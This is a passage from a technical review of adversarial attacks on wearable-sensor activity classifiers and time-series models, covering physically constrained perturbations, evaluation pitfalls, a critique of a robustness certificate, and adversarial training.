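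Applying the same rotation to every accelerometer and gyroscope reading, as if the wearer had attached the device at another angle, is a simple alteration that passes both checks. Oishi and colleagues warn that random rotations often include angles at which nobody would wear the device, and that they don't account for shifts in its position.

### Rules in equations, data and simulators

Some rules are linear, which makes projection simple. In a heart recording, each of the three basic limb leads measures the voltage between two limbs, and lead I plus lead III always equals lead II. An altered recording must satisfy the same equation, so the perturbation must too. With φ = (1, −1, 1) for leads I, II and III, the rule is φ · δ = 0, and the nearest perturbation that obeys it is

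δ − φ (φ · δ)/(φ · φ).

If the attacker wants to add 0.3 millivolts to lead II alone, the projection instead adds 0.2 millivolts to lead II and 0.1 millivolts to each of the other two leads.

*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) builds equations relating sensor readings into attacks on power grids and water-treatment plants. In a power grid, for example, the current through one meter must equal the sum of the currents through the two meters it feeds. The method also allows inequalities, such as a main pipe carrying more water than two of its branches combined. Operators of these systems already discard readings that break such rules, so an attacker's false readings may never reach the classifier if they ignore the rules.

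An attacker who doesn't know the physical rules can try to learn them from data. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) looks for a vector c whose product with every normal sample is close to zero, and uses that relation to constrain the attack. The learned constraint may reflect how people behaved in the dataset rather than physics. If everyone stands with an upright phone, the sideways axis always reads about 0, and the method would rule out any tilt. If people hold their phones at every angle, gravity gives readings in all directions and there is no linear rule to find, because the physical rule constrains the length of the reading, which is not a linear function of the axis values.

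Bone length plays a similar role for human bodies. *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction* (2023) alters recorded joint positions and penalises changes in the distance between connected joints, as well as unnatural changes over time. Without the distance penalty, limbs stretch and a viewer can easily see the attack. An ankle accelerometer doesn't record where the knee is, so a tester would need a model of the body before applying this penalty to worn sensors.

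Oishi and colleagues use such a model, a simulator called WIMUSim. Its settings describe the wearer's skeleton, joint movements, and each sensor's position, noise, and offset. It calculates the accelerometer and gyroscope readings together from these settings, so they agree by construction. They use it to create training data, but a tester could also search its settings for signals that the classifier mislabels. For instance, she could move a wrist sensor along the forearm and know that the wearer is still walking. Changing the joint movements would be more likely to make the label wrong. WIMUSim also needs motion-capture or video data recorded alongside the sensor readings to fit its settings, and many activity datasets have neither.

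### One compromised sensor out of three

An attacker who controls every channel can adjust them together to keep them consistent. But in an electrocardiogram, lead II must equal the sum of leads I and III, so an attacker who controls only lead II can't change it without breaking that rule. No exact equation links sensors worn on different limbs, so an attacker who controls only one of them has more freedom to alter its readings.

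Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022), in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, tested an attack through one sensor device using the MHEALTH dataset, in which ten people performed 12 activities with sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. The attacker controls the ankle device, which supplies 9 of the 23 channels (three each from an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer), and can neither see nor change the other 14. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) uses the same dataset but, as Kurniawan and colleagues point out, lets the attacker alter every channel.

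The attack has three parts:

1. An estimator learns to predict the chest and wrist readings from the ankle readings. Kurniawan and colleagues train it as a GAN, using recordings from people other than the victims.
2. A generator receives ankle readings from the victims, with the estimator filling in the missing channels. It learns a perturbation that makes the classifier output a chosen activity. Only the ankle channels change.
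3. During the attack, the generator works from the ankle readings alone.

The attacker doesn't know the current wrist and chest readings, but she has the complete knowledge of the classifier needed to train the generator. The classifier was a recurrent network trained on eight people, and the remaining two were the victims.

Kurniawan and colleagues first gave the generator the real chest and wrist readings during training, as a best case for the attacker. More than half of the attacks succeeded even for the hardest pair of activities. Every attempt to get arm raising classified as knee bending succeeded. Getting jogging classified as running was among the hardest, although the two movements are similar. This suggests that the attack does not work by imitating the target activity, since imitation should have made that pair easy.

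Attacks succeeded less often when the attacker had to rely on the estimator. Its mean squared error, averaged over the 12 activities, was 22.3 when trained on data from five people and 30.1 when trained on data from three. Even with the three-person estimator, many attempts to turn arm-raising into walking succeeded, but most attempts to turn it into jogging or jumping failed. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the classifier relied on each device. For walking, the ankle readings had the most influence, so the attacker needed to know little about the rest of the body.

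The generator's loss doesn't require the altered ankle signal to be consistent with the wrist and chest signals, or the ankle's accelerometer and gyroscope readings to be consistent with each other. For example, when the attack turns arm-raising into "walking", the wrist data still show both arms going up. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a defender could look for such inconsistencies, but they didn't test this.

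A defender could start with the estimator itself, using it to predict the wrist and chest readings from the ankle readings and flagging windows where the predictions differ greatly from the real readings. An attacker could add the same difference to her loss, though she would have to use estimates in place of readings she can't see. Because the estimator makes errors on new people, the defender would have to tolerate large differences or raise many false alarms.

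Choosing the ankle probably helped the attack. A classifier that used only the ankle device recognised 99% of walking windows, while one that used only the wrist recognised 53%. Kurniawan and colleagues report no attacks from the wrist or chest. They list a setting ε = 0.3 without saying whether it limits the perturbation, so the size of the changes is unclear.

### One reading in several windows

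Perturbations must also be physically consistent across overlapping windows. With 50% overlap, almost every reading falls in two windows. The sensor records each reading only once, so the reading can have only one perturbation. But an attack that perturbs each window separately may add 0.1 to a reading in the first window and subtract 0.1 from it in the second.

An attacker on a server could alter the two copies differently, but a program that compares the second half of one window with the first half of the next would detect the mismatch. The nearest consistent change is to give both copies the average of the two perturbations, which is 0 in this example. Averaging finished perturbations can therefore cancel much of the attack.

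The attacker does better to add the gradients from overlapping windows during the search. If raising a shared reading changes the loss at a rate of 3 in the first window and −1 in the second, the total rate is 2, so the attacker should raise it. With 75% overlap, as in Saeb and colleagues' system, each reading belongs to four windows.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, develop this idea for forecasting. Their networks read 96 time steps and predict the next 96, and the window moves forward one step at a time, so most readings fall in 96 windows. The attack stores one perturbation for each time step of the whole series and repeats these steps ten times:

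1. Cut the altered series into windows and compute the gradient of the forecasting error for each.
2. For every time step, add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it.
3. Combine the total with the totals from earlier rounds, which keeps the search from changing direction too easily.
4. Move the reading by 1% of its original value in the direction that raises the error, up to a limit of 10%.

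Su and colleagues tested the method on data from power-grid transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic, using four forecasting networks. The table shows the average increase in mean squared error. "Best alternative" is the strongest of eight existing attacks. In the transfer columns, the attacker computed the perturbations on a different network from the one attacked.

| Data | White-box: best alternative | White-box: summed gradients | Transfer: best alternative | Transfer: summed gradients |
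|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 6.4% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Electricity use | 8.4% | 25.7% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The comparison favours the new method. The existing attacks compute a separate perturbation for each window. To make them consistent, Su and colleagues chose one of the candidates at random for each time step, which mixes pieces of perturbations that were not designed to work together. The 25.7% figure also depends heavily on one network, whose error rose by 55.6%.

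The study doesn't test activity recognition. The summing step would carry over to a classifier with overlapping windows, but the 10% limit would not, because it scales with each reading. On a resting phone, it allows the vertical reading to rise from 9.8 to 10.78, which is inconsistent with gravity, but hardly lets a sideways reading of 0 change, which rules out even a slight tilt. The attack also needs the true future values to compute the forecasting error, so it can't run on live data as described.

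### Movements that people faked

A tester can avoid all these penalties and projections by asking people to fool the classifier with their own movements. The recordings are then physically consistent, and overlapping windows match automatically. The true label is also known because someone watched the person move.

Saeb and colleagues asked 14 volunteers to fool an activity classifier by changing how they moved. An Android phone computed 260 features from each four-second window of accelerometer and gyroscope data, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, labelled the window as sitting or walking. Each volunteer first trained a personal classifier by sitting normally for five minutes and walking normally for another five. They then tried to make it detect walking while they sat, and sitting while they walked. The phone beeped whenever it detected the true activity,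 so they could adjust their movements. They earned $2 for each trial in which they fooled the classifier more than half of the time. After each success, the researchers added the new data to the training set and the volunteer tried again.

Four of the 14 volunteers never succeeded, and the other ten succeeded in one to three rounds according to the results section, although the abstract mentions five rounds of retraining. Most volunteers fooled the first classifier more than 95% of the time, and their success rate fell after each retraining. Seated volunteers shook the phone, drew circles with it, or put it in a pocket and moved their legs. Walking volunteers mostly tried to walk very smoothly, and some moved the phone by hand to soften the impact of each step.

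To check whether the classifiers generalized to other people, Saeb and colleagues trained them on data from some volunteers and tested them on the deceptive movements of the rest, keeping the amount of training data equal.

| Training volunteers | Trained on normal data | Trained on normal and deceptive data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 38% | about 59% |
| 13 | about 47% | about 84% |

The abstract compares 38% with 84%, but that difference combines the effects of deceptive data and more volunteers. With 13 volunteers, the deceptive data raised accuracy by about 37 percentage points, but accuracy on normal movements barely changed. Accuracy could fall below 50%, the level of random guessing, because the volunteers had chosen their movements to produce the wrong label.

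The faked signals are not small alterations of an original, so they can't be used to measure robustness within a norm limit. They also cover only the tricks that people thought of in a short session. Saeb and colleagues excluded others, such as handing the phone to someone else or attaching it to a pet.

### Perturbing a live radio signal

Volunteers can't reproduce a perturbation computed separately for each sensor reading. In *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a survey that hasn't been peer reviewed, Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues (2026) found no physical tests of such attacks on worn motion sensors. They did find tests on Wi-Fi and radar sensing, where an attacker can transmit the perturbation.

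Wi-Fi sensing relies on how bodies disturb radio signals. Every packet starts with a preamble that the receiver already knows, so the receiver can compare it with what arrives and estimate the state of the channel. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*, alter the preamble at the router to stop a device from monitoring people without their consent. Their system, GRAW, faces several limits that an attack on stored data doesn't:

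- It can't see the future. GRAW uses the five most recent channel estimates, about a tenth of a second of data, and learns to imitate perturbations that an ordinary gradient attack computed from complete recordings.
- It has little time. When someone moves at 1.5 m/s, an estimate of a 5 GHz channel stays valid for only about 20 milliseconds. GRAW computes each perturbation in 0.6 milliseconds.
- It doesn't know when the classifier's window begins or how long it lasts.
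- One altered preamble reaches all of the receiver's antennas, so GRAW can't choose a separate change for each.
- A strong perturbation stops the Wi-Fi connection from carrying data.

Because every antenna receives the same preamble, GRAW projects the desired changes in the channel estimates onto the changes it can actually make. Let h list the channel's strength at each antenna and a the desired changes. Altering the preamble by a fraction s changes the estimates by s · h, which is closest to a when s = (h · a)/‖h‖². If h = (2, 1) and a = (1, −1), then s = 0.2 and the actual changes are (0.4, 0.2), so the second antenna's estimate moves in the wrong direction. This restriction weakened the attack only slightly in the experiments. To halve the classifier's accuracy, GRAW needed less than 1.9 decibels more perturbation than a hypothetical attacker who could send each antenna its own preamble.

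Kim and colleagues report that GRAW reduced all seven classifiers they tested to the level of random guessing. It needed at most 1.9 decibels more perturbation (about 24% more amplitude) than attacks that alter the classifier's input directly to achieve the same effect. Those attacks also had to work without access to the target classifier, so a white-box attack might have widened the gap.

In a live test with two antennas at each end, GRAW cut accuracy by more than half while 99.7% of packets still arrived. The perturbation was large, at 4 decibels below the preamble, or about 63% of its amplitude by the usual conversion. It only had to be small enough to keep the connection working and did not need to escape human notice.

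GRAW's signals are real transmissions, but the channel estimates they produce don't have to match any movement in the room. The signals are useful for hiding someone's activity, but a tester can't use them to find out which movements the classifier would mislabel on its own. Ordinary Wi-Fi chips don't let software alter the preamble, so Kim and colleagues used programmable radios. They expect router manufacturers would have to build in the ability to alter it.

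## Testing a classifier with constrained examples

After choosing a constraint, such as a DTW limit or the gravity rule, a tester runs an attack and counts how often the classifier mislabels the altered windows. This count depends on the attack, the constraint and the windows chosen as well as on the classifier, so the attack's success rate alone is weak evidence about robustness.

### What a result should include

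To interpret a success rate, a reader needs to know:

- What the attacker could see and change, including gradients, training data, queries and channels.
- The constraint, its limit and the units. An l2 limit also depends on the length of the window. Burzer, King and colleagues (2026), in *HARENA*, point out that researchers cut one popular dataset, PAMAP2, into windows of 1.28, 4 or 5.12 seconds. Spread evenly over a window four times as long, the same l2 limit allows only half as much change per reading.
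- What counts as success. With six activities, a classifier that picks labels at random makes a mistake 83% of the time but picks one chosen wrong label only 17% of the time.
- How many altered windows met the constraint.
- How accurate the classifier was on the same windows before the attack. If it mislabels 20% of them, an untargeted attack that changes nothing can score 20%.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 walking windows correctly. An attack changes the classifier's label for 60 of those 90, but only 45 of the 60 altered windows meet the constraint. The success rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%. A tester who ignored the constraint and counted the ten original errors as successes would report 70 out of 100, or 70%.

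Even the 50% assumes that the 45 windows still show walking, which the tester has to check separately.

### When an attack fails

After a failed attack, either there is no adversarial example within the limit or the search missed it.

*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, a 2020 preprint by Sah and Ghasemzadeh, describes targeted attacks on a neural network trained on phone recordings. The goal was to make the network output "sitting". FGSM succeeded on 37% of windows and BIM on 99.3% under the same limit. A tester who had run only FGSM, the weaker search, might have concluded that the network resisted most targeted attacks.

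Tight constraints make this mistake more likely because they leave a small, awkwardly shaped set of signals to search. Under the gravity rule, for instance, two angles determine all 600 readings from a phone at rest, apart from noise. An attack that changes each reading separately leaves the allowed set at almost every step, and projecting the signal back may cancel most of the attack's progress.

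For such a small set, the tester doesn't need gradients. She can generate a window for every orientation in steps of one degree, about 65,000 in all, and check whether the classifier labels any of them as jogging. If it never does, she has good evidence that it is robust to orientation, although she hasn't tested noise or the angles in between.

Most constraints allow far too many signals to test every one. The tester can instead restart the search from several random points, run it for longer and loosen the limit step by step. If the success rate falls as the limit loosens, as it did for the Wasserstein attack, the search is failing to find adversarial examples that exist. The tester can also try examples computed on another network. If those fool the classifier where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack missed adversarial examples.

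### Checking the constraint after the search

A penalty method such as TSA-STAT can also return a window that gets the target label but breaks the constraint. If the search runs out of steps, Belkhouja and Doppa keep the coefficients with the lowest total loss. Suppose the classifier gives two candidates the target label. The first has a label loss of −20 and a statistical loss of 20.5, and the second has −2 and 3. The search keeps the first because its total is lower (0.5 against 1), although its statistics have changed nearly seven times as much.

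A tester can avoid this by checking the label and each feature limit separately during the search, and keeping only candidates that pass every check. She should repeat the checks on the final window after clipping it to the sensor's range and rounding it to its resolution, because rounding can undo a small attack or push a feature outside its limit.

Universal attacks must be checked on every new window, because coefficients that preserve the mean of one walking window may not preserve the mean of the next.

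### Transfer between models, people and devices

A tester may also want to know how much damage an attacker could do without access to the classifier's internals. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of their preprint, considers an attacker who has full access to her own source classifier but can only submit windows to the target classifier and observe its labels. It studies four kinds of transfer, in which the two classifiers differ in learning method, the people who supplied the training data, the position of the sensor on the body, or the whole dataset.

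The accelerometer recordings came from three datasets and were cut into 2.56-second windows. In the first dataset, 30 people wore a phone at the waist in a laboratory. The second was MHEALTH. In the third, seven people went about their day with a phone and a smartwatch.

Untargeted attacks transferred well in most cases, but the success rate of targeted attacks ranged from 0% to 80%. Transfer fell sharply as the two classifiers' data became less similar. It also depended on the sensor's position, the learning method, the number of samples and whether the training data included everyone.

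The table gives the preprint's results for transfer between learning methods on MHEALTH. Sah and Ghasemzadeh computed all the examples on the neural network.

| Classifier | Error on unaltered test data | BIM, any wrong label | Carlini-Wagner, any wrong label | BIM, "sitting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (source) | 2.8% | 97.0% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Decision tree | 7.8% | 84.6% | 38.9% | 18.9% |
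| Nearest neighbours | 3.9% | 79.7% | 3.7% | 26.5% |
| Logistic regression | 10.1% | 81.2% | 14.2% | 72.3% |
| Random forest | 3.6% | 85.6% | 12.0% | 5.2% |
| Support vector classifier | 9.5% | 80.5% | 7.3% | 31.5% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the source network every time, but the nearest-neighbour classifier's error rate was about the same as on ordinary data. The attack searches for the smallest change that fools the source network, so its examples lie just across that network's decision boundary, and another classifier's boundary may be elsewhere. BIM keeps changing the input up to the allowed limit, so its examples are more likely to cross other classifiers' boundaries too.

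Sah and Ghasemzadeh scaled every input to between −1 and 1 and set the limit, ε, to 0.5, a quarter of the full range. The strong untargeted transfer in the table may not hold under a tighter limit, and changes this large may also alter the true class.

The inputs in these tests were 45 summary features per window, because decision trees and similar methods don't usually work on raw readings. An attack that changes each feature separately can produce a combination of values that no real window could have. For example, a window's mean and standard deviation determine its RMS, so if an attack changes only the RMS, nobody could produce the same features by altering sensor readings, whatever access they had.

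The choice of windows also affects the error rates. On the waist-phone data, the support vector classifier mislabelled 7.6% of the Carlini-Wagner examples but 23.6% of ordinary test windows. An attack is unlikely to have corrected so many errors, so the attacked windows were probably a selected subset, perhaps those the source network had labelled correctly. To separate transfer from ordinary mistakes, a reader would need each classifier's error rate on those same windows before the attack.

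When adversarial examples are tested across people or body sites, ordinary mistakes can make up a large part of the score. Burzer and colleagues found that activity classifiers' performance drops by a median of 15 points on people who weren't in the training data. A classifier trained on chest recordings may also mislabel an unaltered wrist window. An untargeted score for wrist-to-chest transfer is therefore informative only when compared with the chest classifier's error rate on unaltered wrist windows. Ordinary mistakes affect targeted scores less, because they often produce a label other than the target.

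### Vulnerability by sensor type

Kurniawan, Siregar and colleagues (2025) compared sensors by attacking them one at a time in *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They used ten-second windows from MHEALTH and a recurrent network trained on eight people and tested on two others. The attacker has complete access to the network, whereas in the earlier ankle experiment she could not see the other devices' readings.

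For each of eight sensors, the attack aimed to make the classifier output each of the 12 activity labels, using up to 50 correctly classified windows per label. It first ran PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. If that failed, it ran a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Overall, 96.5% of attempts succeeded.

| Sensor | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| Accelerometers (chest, wrist, ankle) | 97.8% to 99.8% |
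| Gyroscopes (wrist, ankle) | 96.7% to 99.0% |
| Magnetometers (wrist, ankle) | 91.0% to 95.5% |
| Heart sensor (chest) | 92.3% |

Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that accelerometers are the most vulnerable sensors. But they scaled the data to between 0 and 1 and let PGD change each reading by up to 0.6, so a reading in the middle of the range could take any value on the scale. Changes that large come close to replacing the sensor's signal, so the ranking may reflect how much the network relies on each sensor instead of how easily small changes mislead it.

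PGD succeeded in 87.3% of attempts while staying within the 0.6 limit. The Carlini-Wagner stage, which has no such limit, raised the total to 96.5%, so about one attempt in eleven succeeded without having to stay within 0.6.

Other figures in the preprint don't fit the stated limit. If each of 1,500 readings (three channels of 500) changes by at most 0.6, the l2 norm of the perturbation can't exceed 0.6 × √1500, or about 23.2, but Kurniawan and colleagues report an average of 24.7 for PGD. They also divide the combined attack's average norm, 23.1, by a data span of 1,359.75 and describe the result as 1.7% of the range. This ratio doesn't measure the size of a typical change, because an l2 norm combines the changes to all the readings. For 1,500 readings, a norm of 23.1 implies a typical change of about 0.6, the full limit.

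The span also raises doubt about whether the data was scaled to between 0 and 1, because scaled data would have a span of 1. If the attack ran on unscaled readings, the same limit would be much stricter for a sensor whose readings are in the hundreds than for an accelerometer. That difference alone could produce a ranking of sensors.

The success rates are also close to 100%, which leaves little room for differences between sensors. Of 600 attempts per sensor, one failed on the ankle accelerometer (99.8% success) and 54 failed on the wrist magnetometer (91.0%). Kurniawan and colleagues report that this gap is statistically significant, but the test windows come from two people and each overlaps the next by 90%, so the attempts are far from independent. A smaller limit and more people would give a better comparison. The preprint also gives two values for the network's accuracy on unaltered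 data, 94.3% and 98.22%.

Most of the perturbations' power lay below 5 Hz, which Kurniawan and colleagues take as a sign that they are biomechanically plausible. However, slow changes to the accelerometer data alone can pass a frequency check while the gyroscope data still reflect the original movement. The perturbations also worked poorly when applied to another sensor of the same type, with success rates of 28% to 42%.

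An ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded in only 51% of attempts. Its only limit was the valid range of the data, so it could have found every example that PGD found. The low success rate reflects a poor search, probably because Kurniawan and colleagues fixed the constant c at 0.01, which puts nearly all the weight on keeping the perturbation small.

### The TSA-STAT certificate

Attacks can show that a classifier fails, but a tester who wants proof that it won't fail needs a certificate. Belkhouja and Doppa offer one for changes in a signal's mean. It works by adding random noise to a window many times and counting the classifier's answers:

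1. Choose a shift for each channel, μ, and a covariance matrix Σ, which sets how strongly the noise varies and how its parts vary together.
2. Draw noise from two Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions with the same covariance Σ. One has mean μ and the other has mean zero.
3. Add each noise sample to the original window X and record the label. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Calculate the share of votes that each label receives under each kind of noise. If the winners differ, decline to give a certificate.
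5. If every vote under the shifted noise goes to one label, return the largest channel shift in μ as the bound. Otherwise, compute the bound from the two largest vote shares, p₁ and p₂.

The computation in step 5 uses the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions P and Q differ:

D(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σᵢ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α).

The sum runs over all labels, and the tester can choose any positive α other than 1. The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same.

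Belkhouja and Doppa rely on a result by Li, Chen, Wang and Carin from 2019. If two sets of votes have different winners, their divergence must be at least

B = −ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M), where M = ( ½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)) )^(1/(1−α)).

M is a kind of average of the two largest shares. When one class clearly wins the vote, M is small and B is large, so only a large divergence can overturn the result.

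The votes can't diverge more than the noise that produced them, because passing two distributions through the same classifier never makes them easier to tell apart. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the divergence is (α/2) μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The winner therefore stays the same whenever

(α/2) μᵀΣ⁻¹μ < B.

Suppose the top label gets 90% of the votes and the next gets 10%. With α = 2, M is 0.18 and B is 1.02. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² is added independently to each of a WISDM window's 600 readings, a shift of m in every reading gives a divergence of 600m². The top label can't change as long as m is below about 0.041 m/s².

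The published theorem uses Σ where the argument needs its inverse. With accelerations, μᵀΣμ is measured in (m/s²)⁴, but a divergence has no units, so the formula must be wrong. The error also means that, for the same votes, making the noise twice as strong halves the bound instead of doubling it. Belkhouja and Doppa observe that their bounds shrink faster with stronger noise and attribute this to unstable inputs, but the formula alone could cause the same pattern.

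Belkhouja and Doppa report that 83% of WISDM test inputs held at a bound of 0 and about 28% had a bound of 1 or more. A bound of 0 allows no shift, so the 83% figure is close to an ordinary accuracy score. They call the remaining 17% vulnerable, but this kind of method can fail to certify an input that no attack would change.

The 28% appears to depend on the error in the formula. This experiment used 1,000 samples and set the diagonal entries of Σ to 0.1. With those settings, the corrected formula gives a bound of at most about 0.8 when the vote isn't unanimous, whatever the other entries of Σ are. Unanimous votes return the chosen shift, which was 0.01.

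That last rule can also give a window with unanimous votes a much smaller bound than one with nearly unanimous votes, which is odd. As printed, the method gives a window with 1,000 identical votes a bound of 0.01. If the noise in the three channels is uncorrelated, a window with 999 votes for one label and one for another gets a bound of about 4.7.

Vote shares are also estimates. Even after 1,000 identical votes, the true share of other labels could be about 0.3%. A sound certificate would replace p₁ and p₂ with conservative bounds that account for this uncertainty, and would hold with a stated probability.

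### What the certificate covers

Belkhouja and Doppa guarantee that F gives X and X′ the same label if every channel mean of X′ lies within the bound of the corresponding mean of X. This can't be right as stated, because a zero-mean perturbation, however large, leaves every channel mean unchanged and so satisfies any bound, including 0.

A window of someone standing still and a window of the same person walking with the phone at the same average angle have nearly the same channel means, because the ups and downs of each stride largely cancel. Adding a small constant to each channel of the walking window makes the means identical, so the difference between the two windows has a mean of zero in every channel. The stated guarantee would then require F to give both windows the same label, so any classifier that can tell them apart is a counterexample.

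What the corrected proof covers is narrower. The classifier in question is the majority vote, G(X), which is the label that F gives most often to X plus zero-mean noise. F itself can still change its answer at a point where most of the noisy copies around it keep theirs. The perturbation must also be a shift in the mean of the noise, which amounts to adding one constant to all the readings in a channel. With the votes taken under zero-mean noise, the result is

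G(X + c) = G(X),

for every constant offset c that satisfies the inequality, with c in place of μ. Zigzags, reordered readings and slower strides fall outside this family even when they leave the mean alone. To cover them with Gaussian noise, the tester would need a limit on the whole perturbation, such as an l2 limit.

Belkhouja and Doppa also argue that a bound on the mean yields bounds on the other statistics. But adding a constant to a channel leaves its standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis unchanged, so the proof doesn't cover changes in those features. Their derivation varies the mean μ in the formulas for skewness and kurtosis while keeping the readings fixed, which can't happen in a real signal because the mean is computed from the readings.

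A guarantee for constant offsets could still be useful because real accelerometers have them. A developer could certify that a slight miscalibration in a watch would not change the label. But she would have to deploy the majority vote, which means running the network hundreds or thousands of times for each window. Burzer and colleagues note that activity classifiers usually run on the device itself, with little memory, computing power and energy to spare.

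### Benchmarks and foundation models

*HARENA* is a public benchmark that compares 16 neural architectures and three older methods on 29 activity datasets. It measures how well each classifier performs on people who were not in its training data, and the resources it needs to run on a phone, a watch and a microcontroller. Its stated measures do not include adversarial robustness. Burzer and colleagues mention RobustBench, a leaderboard for adversarial robustness, only as an example of a regularly updated benchmark. Their table comparing *HARENA* with eight earlier frameworks and studies also has no column for adversarial tests.

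The 2025 survey *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* calls making these classifiers robust to attacks "still underexplored" and notes that the field lacks standard evaluation protocols. HARENA's common data preparation would make a shared adversarial test easier to add, but its organisers would still have to choose comparable limits for datasets with different sensors, window lengths and scaling.

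Developers have also built foundation models for wearables, which they train on very large collections of recordings and then adapt to many tasks. *Inertia-1* (2026) uses more than 18.2 million hours of accelerometer data. Its evaluations on 15 datasets cover activity recognition, disease prediction and freezing of gait, a symptom in which a person briefly can't step forward. The summary of those evaluations includes no adversarial test, and there appears to be no published adversarial test for any wearable foundation model from 2025 or 2026.

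The closest work, *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), attacks six general-purpose forecasting models on eight datasets without retraining them. It uses 300-step PGD as well as black-box attacks, one limited to 500 queries. It also examines the effects of perturbation size and position, input length and model size. The attacks aim to make forecasts less accurate, so the results don't show how often a wearable classifier would mistake one activity for another.

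Foundation models would also need their own transfer test. Many developers may build classifiers by adding a small final layer to the same pretrained network. If that network is public, an attacker can compute its gradients and look for signals that it represents as a different activity, without knowing any developer's final layer. A tester could measure how well such examples transfer by computing them on the shared network alone and trying them on several classifiers built from it, with the same constraint and the same unaltered windows for each.

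## Training on constrained examples

In adversarial training, a developer trains a classifier on altered windows that mislead it, giving each one the label of its original window. Researchers do this in two ways, which differ in how often they run the attack.

### A fixed batch or new examples at every step

The simpler procedure adds a fixed batch of altered windows to the training data:

1. Train a first network on the original windows.
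2. Attack it once for each window, and copy the original's label to the altered window.
3. Train a second network on the original and altered windows together.

With N original windows Xᵢ, M altered windows X′ⱼ and network weights w, step 3 minimises

1/(N + M) · [ Σᵢ L(Xᵢ, yᵢ; w) + Σⱼ L(X′ⱼ, yⱼ; w) ],

where L is the loss, as before. Belkhouja and Doppa describe adversarial training in these terms. The procedure suits slow attacks such as DTW-AR, because the attack runs only once for each window.

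The altered windows target the first network's errors, and the second network may have different ones. The second network can also learn to infer the true label from the perturbation, because the attack pushes each window away from that label. For example, if the only classes are normal and abnormal heartbeats, a push toward "abnormal" means the heartbeat is normal. A network that learns such clues will do well on the altered windows without becoming harder to fool. This is called label leaking, and Belkhouja and Doppa kept their FGSM and PGD perturbations small partly to avoid it.

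Min-max training makes new examples throughout:

1. Draw a small batch of original windows.
2. Attack the network with its current weights to alter each window in the batch.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered windows.
4. Repeat with another batch.

The objective is

min over w of (1/N) Σᵢ max L(X′, yᵢ; w), where the maximum covers every X′ with d(Xᵢ, X′) ≤ ε.

Here d is any measure of distance. The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers this way, with PGD as the attack. If the network learns a shortcut, the next round of attacks can exploit it, but each training step takes more computation because it includes an attack.

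### When the old label is wrong

Both procedures assume that the altered window still belongs to its original class. If an attack turns a walking window into one that really shows standing, the training data will contain a standing window labelled "walking".

A few such errors may do little harm. Suppose the training data contains 100 genuine standing windows that look nearly alike, and an attack adds 50 similar windows labelled "walking". A flexible network that minimises the usual cross-entropy loss will give these windows a 100/150, or 67%, probability of standing, so it still classifies the genuine ones correctly, but with less confidence than it should. If the attack adds 150 windows instead of 50, the probability of standing falls to 40%, and the network mislabels the genuine ones.

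Min-max training can make the problem worse because the attack searches for the highest loss. Suppose the perturbation limit allows a walking window to be changed into a genuine standing window. A classifier that labels the standing window correctly gives "walking" a low probability there, so the loss under the walking label is high. Maximising the loss can therefore push the attack toward the standing window. If the attack reaches it, the next training step penalises the correct answer.

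Belkhouja and Doppa argue that this is why training on norm-limited examples lowers accuracy on real data. If they are right, training on examples with better constraints should lower it less.

### Accuracy on unaltered signals

*Adar* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2019), an early study of wearables, used simple attacks to lower a deep neural network's accuracy at activity recognition from 95.1% to 3.4%, and a convolutional network's from 93.1% to 16.8%. Adversarial training then raised the first network's accuracy on adversarial examples by 49.1% in the worst case, but lowered its accuracy on clean samples by 13.2%.

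If these changes are percentage points, the error rate on ordinary windows rose from 4.9% to 18.1%. The training would reduce the total number of errors only if an attacker altered more than about one window in five. Few wearers face attacks that frequent, so the retrained network would be worse for most of them.

Belkhouja and Doppa compared training on TSA-STAT examples, which limit changes in statistical features, with training on FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and PGD examples. They measured accuracy on unaltered test data from nine datasets, using three convolutional architectures. Training on examples from the three older attacks lowered accuracy overall, and FGSM examples lowered it most. Training on TSA-STAT examples did not lower accuracy overall, and it raised accuracy on some datasets. On Synthetic Control, accuracy rose from 90% to 97% with one architecture, and on Chlorine Concentration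 it rose from 83% to 96% with another.

Both gains cut the error rate by more than two thirds, though neither dataset comes from a worn sensor. Belkhouja and Doppa single out these two results from 27 combinations of dataset and architecture, so the results are weak evidence of the typical gain.

### Why else accuracy might rise or fall

The results fit the argument about wrong labels, but they would also fit several other explanations.

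Training on altered signals that lie far from all real data does little harm to accuracy on clean data, whatever the signals' labels, because a network can learn those labels without changing its answers on genuine signals. TSA-STAT examples can lie much farther from the originals than norm-limited ones. If they fall where no genuine signals occur, training on them would still preserve accuracy on clean data, even if they were unrealistic. Belkhouja and Doppa's t-SNE maps place TSA-STAT examples near their originals, but this is only weak evidence against this explanation.

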